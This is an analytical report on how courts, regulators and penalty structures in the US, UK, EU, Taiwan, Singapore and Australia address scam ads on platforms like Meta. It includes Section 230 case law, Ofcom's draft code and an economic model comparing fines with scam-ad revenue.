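A platform loses its immunity for an ad if it contributes materially to what is allegedly illegal about it. This test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding people to share a home. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and say what they wanted in a roommate on those points. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the site had no immunity for these questions because they contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination. The site kept its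 immunity for an open box where users could write whatever they liked, because offering a neutral tool that a user then misuses is not a material contribution.

For years this test protected companies that sold ads. In 2009 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against Google over fraudulent ads for mobile phone subscriptions. The claimant said Google's keyword tool had suggested the phrase "free ringtone" to advertisers whose ringtones were not free. The judge treated the tool as neutral, since advertisers could ignore its suggestions.

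Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, got further in June 2024. Scammers had used his face in Facebook ads for fake investments, and he sued Meta in California for negligence and for misusing his name and likeness. He alleged that Meta's advertising tools helped determine what the finished ads looked like. Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds. Immunity is a defence, so Meta could win at that stage only if the complaint itself showed that Meta was immune, and the two sides disputed whether the tools were neutral. Pitts let Forrest try to prove that Meta had helped to write the ads, without deciding whether it had.

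Other claimants have failed to find such a link. In June 2026 Judge George Russell, in Baltimore, threw out a lawsuit over real-estate ads that fraudsters had created on Facebook, holding that Section 230 protected Meta (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). An argument like the Frankfurt court's would have had little chance there, because the appeals court whose rulings bind Baltimore judges held in 2025 that arranging content by algorithm is part of publishing it.

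Appeals courts disagree on this last point. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child were TikTok's own speech, and so outside Section 230. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2023. For now, a platform that ranks an ad loses its immunity in Frankfurt but usually not in the United States.

A lawsuit by two Florida financial advisers, John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, shows how a case can weaken when its claims no longer rest on the ads. They say that fraudsters used their likenesses to promote Pheton Holdings stock. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a California court dismissed their original complaint under Section 230 in March 2026. The advisers then dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in encrypted WhatsApp groups. Meta called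 the concession "fatal" and on 21 May asked Judge Richard Seeborg to end the case for good. In a related case, Bouck, Seeborg had found that Section 230 did not protect Meta because its own AI ad tools had generated the offending images and text. That case later failed on securities-law grounds.

People whose faces appear in scam ads have one more route, depending on where they sue, because Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property claims. This exception doesn't help victims who only lost money. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied it to a state-law right over one's own image, which let a television newsreader, Karen Hepp, sue Facebook over a dating ad that used her photo. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property law, so Forrest could not rely on it for his California claim.

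### Suing over a broken promise

The most promising argument for those victims has been that the platform broke its word. It goes back to a 2009 Ninth Circuit case in which Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. A Yahoo employee promised to deal with them, but nothing happened for about two months. The court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but let her sue over the broken promise, because Yahoo's duty to keep it came from making the promise, not from being a publisher.

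In June 2024 the same court applied this reasoning to scam ads in Calise v. Meta, a case brought by Facebook users who said advertisers there had cheated them. The judges asked where each legal duty came from and what it would require Meta to do. The negligence and unfair-competition claims would have required Meta to check other people's ads, so Section 230 barred them. The contract claims survived because Meta had written in its terms of service that it would take "appropriate action" against harmful content. If Meta meant those words to be binding, it had itself created the duty it owed its users.

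The case is now back before the Ninth Circuit, where the parties dispute what Meta's terms promise. In a September brief, reported in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta says its terms don't commit it to "the impossible task" of keeping every misleading item from users, and that the words about appropriate action only warn users that Meta may remove what they post. The users had argued in July that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). That argument would be strong in a negligence case but helps less in a contract case, because being able to do something is different from having promised to do it.

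A group of consumer organisations supported the users in August. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary (NCLC, 2026), they argue that Meta breaks both its terms and the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract when it knowingly profits from scam ads. The good-faith argument may be the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on Meta having promised a clean platform, but it must still be tied to a term in the contract.

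Someone who lost their savings could win and still recover little. Meta's terms cap its liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid Meta in the past year, whichever is greater, and most users pay nothing. A court might refuse to enforce the cap, but the claimant would have to win that argument too. Any liability based on the terms also lasts only as long as Meta keeps the wording.

In the American cases, claims got past Section 230 when Meta had allegedly helped to make the ad or broken a promise. They failed when Meta could have avoided liability only by checking what other people had written. The scale of the fraud and the fact that Meta was paid for the ads have mattered very little. As Bouck shows, a claim that gets past Section 230 can still fail.

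### Suits over Meta's own statements

Consumer groups and governments have adapted to these rulings by suing over Meta's statements about itself, which the company can't easily blame on its users. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court, alleging that the company misled people about the safety of its platforms.

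Meta asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the whole case. *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026) describes Meta's arguments from the federation's side. Meta says that everyone with a Facebook account accepted terms that prevent the federation from suing in that court, and that those terms make "no guarantees" of safety. It also relies on Section 230. Winters objects that Congress did not design the law to protect paid ads for which Meta provides the targeting and sometimes the content. The text of Section 230 makes no exception for paid ads, so the objection that Meta sometimes provides the content is stronger. The court's ruling on Meta's statements could matter more, because it would address whether a platform can advertise its efforts against scams while telling users in its terms not to rely on them.

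The US Virgin Islands filed a similar suit in its own Superior Court in December 2025, a month after Reuters published Meta's internal estimates. The territory alleges that Meta knowingly profited from scam ads and misled the public about the safety of its platforms, including for children. A government has an advantage over the users in Calise because it doesn't need a contract with Meta and isn't bound by the cap in Meta's terms. But Section 230 still applies to governments that sue under state or territorial law, so the Virgin Islands has to base its case on Meta's own conduct and statements. If it tries to hold Meta responsible for the ads themselves, it faces the same defence that ended the real-estate case.

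## What platforms must check, and when

Section 230 and the hosting exemption determine whether a victim can sue a platform over an ad that has already done harm, but they don't set out what the platform must do about future ads. Several governments have therefore created duties that apply whether or not anyone sues, and these fall into three kinds.

A duty of process requires a platform to run systems that a regulator judges adequate. A duty triggered by notice requires it to deal with an ad once somebody has reported it. Under liability for the outcome, the platform pays for the harm however careful it was. The rules in Britain, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and the EU, and a bill in the US Senate, mostly combine the first two. None of them makes a platform pay for every scam ad that gets through.

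Britain has the most detailed set of duties. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice for Category 1 services* (2026) has 35 measures for the largest social networks, and the version for search engines is nearly the same. Ofcom took comments until 2 October, and no platform has to follow the code yet. The government backed the proposals on 1 December, and Ofcom will gain the power to enforce the code next year, according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

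### Before the ad runs

Under the draft, a platform would check every new advertising account before the account's ads could reach anyone in the UK. The main check is whether the account holder works for the person or company in the ads. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) gives examples of how to find out, such as sending a one-time passcode to an email address on the company's own web domain, matching the account holder's name to the company's officers in the public register, or checking that the account holder can pay with a corporate card. People who advertise their own services would prove their own identity instead.

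A passcode sent to a bank's email address can catch an impostor whom a passport check would miss, because someone who has copied the bank's logo may hold a genuine passport but will struggle to receive the passcode. The check is weaker if the platform relies on what the account holder declares, or on his first ad, to learn whom he is advertising for. The fraudsters who copied Finanzfluss, for example, built up their accounts for weeks before releasing the fakes. The draft tells platforms to repeat the check when an account's details change or when they suspect an earlier check is no longer reliable, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

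The platform would also compare each new account holder with its records of banned advertisers. A single ad that the platform judges fraudulent would be enough for a ban. The ban would also cover the company's other large services, so a fraudster banned from Facebook could not move the same account to Instagram. The platform would have to take reasonable steps to stop him from opening another account, and its ability to do so would depend on how well the sign-up checks had identified him.

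If an account looks risky but there is no proof of fraud, the platform would have to restrict it, for instance by capping its spending, limiting how many people see its ads, or reviewing each ad before it runs. Ofcom's list does not include Meta's practice of charging likely fraudsters more in the auction. A higher price may deter some of them, but it also earns the platform more from each suspicious ad that wins.

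For financial services ads, the platform must also confirm that the advertiser is on the register of firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, and is not on the FCA's list of firms that operate without permission. It may accept ads that an authorised firm has approved or that are legally exempt. If the platform finds a financial ad from an advertiser it has not checked, it must hide the ad until the advertiser passes the check.

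Checking advertisers against a list of authorised firms is probably the best of the early checks against investment scams, because fraudsters can't edit the list. But the platform first has to recognise that an ad is about finance, and an invitation to join a chat group for free tips may not look like a financial ad. A fraudster can also use the name of an authorised firm, so the platform has to check whether the advertiser works there.

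Other governments put more weight on verifying identity. Taiwan requires platforms to verify the publisher of an ad and whoever funds it, according to Winkler Partners. Depending on the risk, platforms may use a digital signature, a one-time password or a comparison of bank accounts. Checking the funder is useful because so many ads come through agencies.

Senator Ruben Gallego introduced the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act*, or SCAM Act, in the US Senate in February 2026. It would require platforms to verify an advertiser's legal name, physical location and government-issued identification. A company would have to provide documents proving that it exists and that the person buying the ad is connected to it. Platforms would also have to take reasonable measures against false, stolen or synthetic identities.

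The EU has concentrated on financial ads. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed the main terms of a new Payment Services Regulation. Financial advertisers would have to show the largest platforms and search engines that they are authorised to offer their services in the country concerned, are exempt, or are acting for someone who is. This is close to the British licence check, but it puts the burden of proof on the advertiser.

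### While the ad runs

An account that passed every check can still be used for fraud, for instance if a fraudster hijacks an honest shop's account. The draft code would require a security mechanism on every advertising account and a way for the owner to report a takeover without logging in, since the hijacker may have changed the password. The platform would then have to stop the account's ads until the owner regained control.

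The draft code is least complete on detecting fraud in the ads themselves, because it doesn't yet require platforms to use detection software. Ofcom explains in *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) that it wanted to settle its policy on scanning user posts first, and that it planned to consult separately on ads in autumn 2026. Many large platforms already use such software, but the code's requirements for it are still undecided.

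The draft requires platforms to work out, at least once a year, which features of ads and accounts point to fraud. They must draw on past removals, complaints, police referrals and other evidence, and use the results to decide which suspicious ads to review first. Platforms may not rely on user reports alone, which seems right because many victims never report the ad. The US Senate bill goes further and would require both automated and manual detection from the start, along with a programme against impersonation.

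Outsiders can help to find scam ads, but only if they can see them. Platforms target ads, so an ad for a fake pension scheme may reach thousands of people in their sixties without being shown to the police officer or celebrity who could recognise it. The draft proposes a public ad library, a searchable archive that anyone in the UK could use without an account. It would show each ad's content, the account behind it, any earlier names of that account, the groups the ad targeted and roughly how many people it was aimed at or reached. Researchers could search the library with software. Ads would stay in it for 12 months after they last ran, which would help victims who are slow to realise what happened.

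Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to maintain ad libraries and keep each ad in them for a year after it last runs. Under Article 26, users must also be able to see on whose behalf an ad appears and, if someone else paid for it, who paid.

Taiwan requires similar information on the ad itself. Each ad must name its publisher and funder and disclose any use of AI to imitate a real person. If space is short, a link is enough. If the platform has verified both parties and considers them low-risk, it may name only one of them.

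Disclosing an advertiser's name probably helps investigators more than readers, since few people are likely to look up an unfamiliar company before clicking. Disclosure works only if the platform has checked the name, and a false name could even make an ad look more trustworthy.

### After a report

A British platform would have to review any ad that someone complains about, unless it finds the complaint manifestly unfounded under a written policy, which it must check every year for mistakes. If the platform's own rules ban that type of scam, the reviewer can check whether the ad breaks them. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the advertiser has committed a crime, which would be hard to do from a picture and a link.

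The draft code names nine public bodies and organisations as trusted reporters, with their own reporting channel. They include the City of London Police, the FCA, the National Crime Agency and the Advertising Standards Authority. A complaint from one of them about an ad within its field always triggers a review. Banks are not on the list, although they see the payments and often hear from the victim first. The nine are a minimum, so a platform could add banks, but the code would not require it to.

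Countries differ most in how long they give a platform to remove a scam ad. Ofcom proposes that platforms remove an ad they have judged fraudulent as quickly as is feasible, and set their own targets for speed and accuracy, with no fixed deadline in hours. In Taiwan, a platform that learns of a suspected scam ad, or receives a notice from the police or a ministry, must remove or block it within 24 hours. It must also suspend the publisher's account and give the police what it knows about the people behind the ad. The US bill would allow 72 hours to investigate a report and another 24 to remove an ad that breaks the rules, so a scam ad could stay up for four days after it is reported without the platform missing a deadline.

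A fixed deadline is easy to enforce and easy for victims to understand, but it encourages platforms to remove ads before checking them properly. A flexible standard gives reviewers time to decide hard cases correctly, but a platform that sets its own target may choose one it already meets. Ofcom would have to monitor those targets closely for the standard to have much effect.

Platforms will block some honest advertisers, and a wrongful ban can be very costly for a small shop that finds most of its customers through Instagram. Under the British draft, advertisers could appeal both the removal of an ad and action against their account, and the platform would have to decide promptly. If it was wrong, it would have to restore the ad or account as far as possible and, where it could, stop its software from taking down the same ad again.

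According to Winkler Partners, a platform that suspends an account to comply with Taiwan's law owes the user no damages, even if the user loses money. The US bill gives advertisers no right to appeal and leaves in place the part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove content in good faith. Under both approaches, a cautious platform is likely to block too much, because it risks a penalty for leaving a scam up and very little for removing an honest ad.

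### A named manager and an annual review

Several of the British measures are about management. Each platform would name one person accountable to its most senior governing body, normally the board, for compliance with the scam-ad duties. That person would have to explain and justify decisions to the board, but the draft does not make them liable for the company's failures. Once a year the board would review how scam ads appear on the service, what has worked, and what it did about problems from the year before. An internal audit team would test whether the measures work, and staff who deal with ads would receive training. Platforms that offer ad generation tools would also have to test them for misuse.

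Under the draft, the platform would have to keep a record of its annual review for at least three years but would not have to publish it. Taiwan requires an annual public report with the number and type of ads removed and the number of accounts suspended. Outsiders can learn little from those figures about how many scam ads got through, but they can at least see when enforcement drops.

The law treats a platform that follows the whole code as complying with the duties the code covers. A platform may choose other methods, but it has to show that they meet the duty. Because the duty concerns systems rather than individual ads, Ofcom can fine a platform only if it finds a fault in how the platform works, such as a missing licence check or a moderation team too small to meet its own targets.

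This arrangement gives platforms certainty, and it is fair in one respect, since fraudsters will beat even a good system some of the time. But platforms may do only the listed steps while fraudsters change their methods. Ofcom says it will keep updating the code, but it took almost three years after the Act passed to publish the first draft.

The US bill offers platforms similar protection. It would make it unlawful for a platform to take money for a fraudulent or deceptive ad if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep the ad off its service. A platform would meet this standard if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had approved its programme and the platform could show that it was enforcing the programme with enough resources.

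But this protection covers only the ban on showing scam ads, and victims could also sue over breaches of the required procedures. A platform with an approved programme might therefore still face a claim for failing to act on a report for a week. The bill would remove the part of Section 230 that has defeated most such claims.

The bill also seems to leave out search engines, although scam ads appear there too. It defines a platform as a service that predominantly provides a forum for users' content.

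### Cost

Ofcom estimates that the measures it could put a price on would cost each service £15 million to £45 million over ten years. It puts the harm from scam ads in the UK at more than £800 million a year. If the code cut people's exposure to these ads by 10% to 30%, the benefit over ten years would be £600 million to £2 billion.

The 10% to 30% range is an illustration, not a forecast, so the benefit is much less certain than the cost. Still, if ten services each paid the highest figure, they would spend £450 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the benefit. The real extra cost should be smaller because many platforms already do part of what the code sets out, although Ofcom found no major platform that does all of it. Ofcom's cost estimate does not yet include the detection software.

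Ofcom deliberately left the revenue platforms lose by removing scam ads out of its cost assessment. The sum is large, but Ofcom does not consider it relevant. This is the right choice, since otherwise a platform could argue that a check was too expensive because it removed many scam ads. The cost to honest advertisers is a better objection to the checks. Ofcom accepts that small businesses will face more checks, but considers this proportionate and relies on appeals to limit the harm.

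### Ads that arrive through intermediaries

Many of these duties are written for platforms that sell their own ads. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) also covers platforms that fill some of their ad space through the open-display market. If a platform has too little control over those ads to carry out a measure, it must use "all reasonable endeavours" to come as close as possible, mainly by working with its intermediaries or placing requirements on them.

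When a user reports an ad that the platform can't see because an outside exchange delivered it, the platform should require the exchange to assess the ad against its contract and keep it off the service if it is fraudulent. The platform could also set its systems to reject any winning bid that doesn't meet its conditions. It need not take commercially unreasonable steps, but a step isn't unreasonable just because it loses revenue. The platform must also record which measures it couldn't carry out, why, and what it did instead.

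The management duties apply in full however the ads arrive, and a platform that hires a contractor to do its checks remains fully responsible for them. This narrows the loophole that platforms could otherwise use by handing their ad sales to others. But an ad from an exchange would still face a weaker standard than one the platform sold directly. Ofcom expects this difference to matter only in limited circumstances.

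### Orders from Singapore and delayed duties in Australia

Singapore's government can impose a duty on one company to address one kind of scam. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the police can order services to take down criminal content, and can also issue an "implementation directive" that requires a service to change how it works. Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams* lists Meta, Carousell, Telegram, WeChat and TikTok as the services designated under the Act.

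On 24 September 2025, Singapore's police gave Meta six days to put measures in place against scammers impersonating senior officials on Facebook (The Star, *Singapore orders Meta to target scammers impersonating government office holders*, 2025). The order covered ads as well as unpaid accounts, profiles and business pages. Impersonation of those officials fell, but scammers switched to people the order did not protect, so the police issued another directive on 27 January 2026. It requires Meta to strengthen its facial recognition in Singapore and to review reports from Singapore users first (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026).

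An order like this can take effect within days, whereas a British code takes years. But it targets a scam the police have already seen, and needs rewriting when fraudsters switch to a different one.

Australia has instead written broad duties for whole industries. Pothapala and colleagues list six: governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. The duty to report is the most unusual, because it is meant to help a social network find the ads that lead people to pay into a scam account once a bank has discovered the account. Most of the six duties have not yet taken effect.

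| Regime | Before the ad runs | After a report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Ofcom's draft code | Link to the advertiser, past bans, signs of risk, financial licence | Review and swift removal, with no fixed deadline | Draft; final statement due by mid-2027 |
| Taiwan, Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act | Identity of publisher and funder | Removal within 24 hours of official notice or awareness | In force |
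| Singapore, Online Criminal Harms Act | Whatever a directive orders, such as facial recognition | Priority for reports from Singapore users | Two directives to Meta, in September 2025 and January 2026 |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | General duty to prevent scams | Duties to disrupt scams, respond and share information | Rules made in August 2026; most duties start 31 March 2027 |
| EU, Payment Services Regulation | Financial advertisers prove their authorisation to the largest platforms | Removal after notice, or possible liability to banks that refund victims | Terms agreed in November 2025; platform duties not yet applicable |
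| US, SCAM Act | Government identification or company documents | 72 hours to investigate, then 24 to remove | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

### One scam ad under three kinds of duty

Suppose a fraudster starts running an ad on a large social network at 9 a.m. on Monday. It shows a well-known television doctor recommending an investment fund that doesn't exist. Ann sends the fund £6,000 on Tuesday. The police report the ad to the platform at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Ben sends £4,000 on Thursday afternoon. The platform removes the ad at 9 a.m. on Friday, 48 hours after the report.

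Under a duty of process like the British one, the regulator would look at how the ad got onto the service and ask whether the platform had checked that the account holder worked for the doctor or the fund, and whether it had looked for the fund on the FCA's register. A platform that did neither would be in breach even if Ann and Ben had ignored the ad. If it made both checks and the fraudster got past them with forged papers, there may be no breach, although two people have lost £10,000. The 48 hours count against the platform only if it could feasibly have moved faster. The duty itself gives Ann and Ben no money in either case.

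A duty triggered by notice starts on Wednesday morning. Taiwan's 24-hour limit required the platform to remove the ad by nine on Thursday, so it was already late when Ben paid. He could seek compensation from both the platform and the fraudster. Ann paid before anyone had reported the ad, so the missed deadline does not help her. Under the US bill's deadlines, the platform would have been on time, because it would still have been investigating when it took the ad down.

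The notice duty puts little burden on the platform, and it is simple to judge whether the platform has met it, but it can't protect the first people who see an ad. Fraudsters know this and can release hundreds of ads in a day, expecting them all to be taken down within days.

Under liability for the outcome, the platform would owe Ann and Ben their money no matter what it had checked or how fast it had acted. Nobody would need to examine its systems, and it would have a strong reason to find the cheapest way of keeping scam ads out. It would also have a reason to turn away small advertisers whose business was not worth the risk.

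The wording of Taiwan's law requires platforms to ensure that no ad involves fraud. In practice, the law sets out a list of measures, and a platform owes compensation only if it has failed in one of its duties. The ministry fines platforms for individual ads, but its first penalties against Meta, in May 2025, were for two ads that did not name the advertiser and funder, not for fraud. A platform can always check whether an ad includes those names.

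Brazil's presumption of fault falls between liability based on process and liability based on outcome. Ann would not need to find out what went on inside the company, but she would still bear the loss if the forged papers would have fooled a careful reviewer.

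## How penalties compare with the revenue from scam ads

Under any of these duties, a platform has to decide whether to run an ad before it knows whether the ad is a scam. Its software estimates the probability, and the platform chooses how high that probability must be before it turns down the sale. That choice depends largely on what a mistake would cost.

### When blocking pays

Suppose an ad earns the platform r and has probability p of being fraudulent. If the platform runs a fraudulent ad, it expects to pay F, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Running the ad earns r − pF on average and blocking it earns nothing, so the platform makes more money by blocking the ad when p is greater than r/F.

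If the penalty for running a scam ad (F) is about 1.05 times the revenue from the ad (r), the platform blocks an ad only when it is at least 95% sure of fraud. If F is ten times r, it blocks any ad with at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and nine in ten ads right at that threshold are honest. If F is less than r, the platform makes more money by running the ad, even when it knows the ad is a scam.

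The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A regulator that penalises one scam ad in 50 would have to set each fine at 500 times the ad's revenue to bring the average penalty per scam ad up to ten times the revenue per ad.

The table illustrates the model by applying three penalties to an invented batch of 1,000 ads. Of these, 900 each have a 1% chance of being fraudulent, 50 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 96% chance, so about 67 are scams. Neither Meta nor a regulator has published such a calculation.

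| Expected penalty (F) | Platform blocks above | Scams blocked | Honest ads blocked | Scams still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × revenue | 95% | 48 | 2 | 19 |
| 10 × revenue | 10% | 58 | 42 | 9 |
| 200 × revenue | 0.5% | 67 | 933 | 0 |

Moving from the first penalty to the second stops ten more scams, but 40 honest advertisers lose their ads. Under the third penalty, the platform stops selling ads.

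The platform can also pay to check advertisers. Suppose a new advertiser would bring in $100 and a perfect check could tell whether it is a fraudster. If the penalty F is ten times revenue, checking an advertiser with a 10% chance of fraud is worth up to $90, because the platform can then accept the nine in ten who are honest without risking the penalty. If F is 1.05 times revenue, a check is never worth more than about $5. A firm that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta the work would cost at least $20 per advertiser, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. In this example, that price makes sense only under the heavier penalty. Real identity checks are far from perfect and so are worth less than this, but a heavier penalty still gives a platform more reason to check advertisers as well as to block them.

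The model leaves out the auction. When a platform blocks the winning ad, the next bidder takes the slot, so the platform loses only the difference between the two prices. If the next bidder pays 80% as much, r is a fifth of what the blocked ad would have paid, and the threshold falls to a fifth of its earlier level. Blocking therefore costs a platform less than its gross revenue from scam ads suggests, at least where honest advertisers are bidding for the same space.

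### Meta's 95% rule

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to the internal documents in the Reuters stories on the Pulitzer Prizes site. In the model, a platform would choose that threshold if it expected a penalty barely larger than the ad's revenue. Meta may have had a different reason, because its rule applies to advertisers rather than single ads, and wrongly banning an honest advertiser loses all of that customer's future business.

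Meta's treatment of repeat offenders is harder to explain as caution. A small advertiser had to be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Each flag adds evidence, so the case for a ban should be stronger after 500 strikes than after eight, whoever the advertiser is. The model does predict leniency towards big spenders if the expected penalty stays the same while the revenue at stake grows.

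According to a Meta document from November 2024, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those pretending to come from a well-known brand or public figure. Meta concluded in the document that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. In another document, it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. Even if Meta paid the full $1 billion every year, the fines would equal about a seventh of its revenue from these ads.

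In the model, a platform facing such a small penalty would block no scam ads, but Meta removes millions of them. It must therefore have other reasons to do so. Meta spokesman Andy Stone points to some, saying that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on its platforms. Fines therefore seem to have added little to the reasons Meta already had, which Ofcom considers too weak.

The November 2024 document also said that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more closely. Stone said this was not company policy. In October 2024 executives had presented chief executive Mark Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, which concentrated on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Managers then set targets for reducing the share of revenue that they attributed to scams and banned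 goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The 2027 target would equal about $9.5 billion at Meta's 2024 revenue.

### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, or less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. The manager in charge noted that the allowance also had to cover honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

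If the limit did restrict the team, it would have mattered more than the 95% rule. A team with a fixed allowance blocks the most obvious fraudsters first and stops when it has used the allowance up, however suspicious the next advertiser looks. A larger fine would then change nothing until managers raised the allowance.

In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with the special protections Meta gives its partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

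Verifying every advertiser would have cost much more, about $2 billion by Meta's estimate. Staff thought Meta might also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, roughly $7.9 billion on 2024 figures, by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Expected fines were up to $1 billion, so it was cheaper not to verify everyone. Stone says Meta turned down the verification firm because its process took too long, not because of the cost, and that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

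### Charging suspects more

Since 2024, Meta has charged suspected scam advertisers higher auction prices, which it calls "penalty bids" internally. Unlike a legal penalty, a penalty bid is paid to Meta.

Suppose the penalty F is twice the normal revenue r, so a profit-seeking platform would block any ad with more than a 50% chance of fraud, including one at 60%. If the platform can charge that advertiser 50% more, its revenue rises to 1.5r, the threshold rises to 75%, and running the ad becomes profitable. The surcharge makes the platform more willing to run the ads it suspects of fraud. A complaint quoted in KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* alleges that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes".

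Stone defended the scheme by saying that tests in the months after it began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If that is right, Meta did not profit from the change overall. He gave no figures for either effect, so we can't tell how many scams the higher prices stopped.

A surcharge can also deter honest advertisers more than fraudsters. A fraudster who hopes to take £6,000 from one victim can afford to pay 50% more for an ad, but a small shop that Meta's software wrongly suspects may not be able to. Beijing Tengze Technology remained on Meta's list of top 200 advertisers although more than half its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and only later cut ties.

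Santa Clara County (2026) argues in its complaint against Meta that scam advertisers also raise prices for legitimate advertisers by competing in the same auctions. This is plausible if the scam advertisers would otherwise be banned. But if they would otherwise bid on equal terms, Meta's surcharge on suspected scammers should weaken their bids and so lower the price that honest rivals pay. Meta would have less incentive to run suspicious ads if the surcharge went to victims or to the state, because those ads would then earn it nothing extra.

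### Capped fines and shares of turnover

A fine with a fixed maximum becomes less effective as the platform grows. If the maximum is $10 million and each scam ad brings in $1,000, the revenue from 10,000 ads covers the fine, and further ads bring in more revenue without increasing the penalty.

A maximum fine tied to turnover can exceed what a large platform earns from scam ads. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Six percent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue alone would be about $11.8 billion, more than the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from its higher-risk scam ads.

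The European Commission took a step towards such a fine on 3 December 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or taken effective measures against it. It also said the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, and that Meta gave users inadequate tools to report the ads. It suggested advertiser verification, better training for reviewers and sharing warnings with banks. Meta can now see the file and reply, and the Commission can fine Meta only if it confirms the findings.

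The maximum fine is six per cent, and the actual amount would depend on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding. Because a fine may come years later and nobody can predict its size, its expected value is much smaller than the maximum. The fine is also for poor systems, so one more scam ad barely changes it. A platform therefore has a reason to build a respectable screening programme, but little reason to lower the threshold for blocking any particular ad.

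A fine for each ad comes closest to the F in the model, since every extra scam ad increases the total. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, so much that Meta's staff thought leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

### Giving up the money

In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million over ads for Canadian online pharmacies that illegally shipped prescription drugs to the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google had known since 2003 that such shipments were generally illegal. It blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but let the Canadian ones continue. Until 2009 its staff helped some of them place and improve their ads.

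Taking away a platform's revenue from scam ads is a weak deterrent on its own. If the platform always had to hand over what a scam ad earned, F would equal r, and the platform would be no worse off for having run the ad. Because authorities catch only some scam ads, F would be less than r, and blocking an ad would never be more profitable than running it. The Google forfeiture went further, because it combined Google's revenue from the ads with the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. The pharmacies' revenue reflected what the ads had led people to spend, which can be many times what the platform charged for them.

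Google changed its behaviour in 2009, two years before it paid. After learning of the investigation, it began to require online pharmacies to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which inspects sites in person and does not certify Canadian pharmacies. It also hired an outside company to find advertisers who were evading its screening. The prospect of a criminal case seems to have been enough, and Section 230 would not have protected Google from one. But Google's task was easier than that of a platform looking for fake investment funds, because the illegal advertisers were openly pharmacies and an independent body could tell it which ones were legitimate.

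Rhode Island, where that investigation was based, is now suing Meta for its profits from scam ads. Most of the deterrent would probably have to come from the refunds and penalties the suit also seeks.

### Refunding the victims

If platforms had to repay victims, the penalty would grow with the harm. An ad might earn a platform £500 and cost two people £10,000 between them. If victims always recovered their money from the platform, F would be 20 times r and the threshold 5%. If only one victim in ten did, F would be twice r and the threshold 50%, so refunds are a strong sanction only if claiming is easy.

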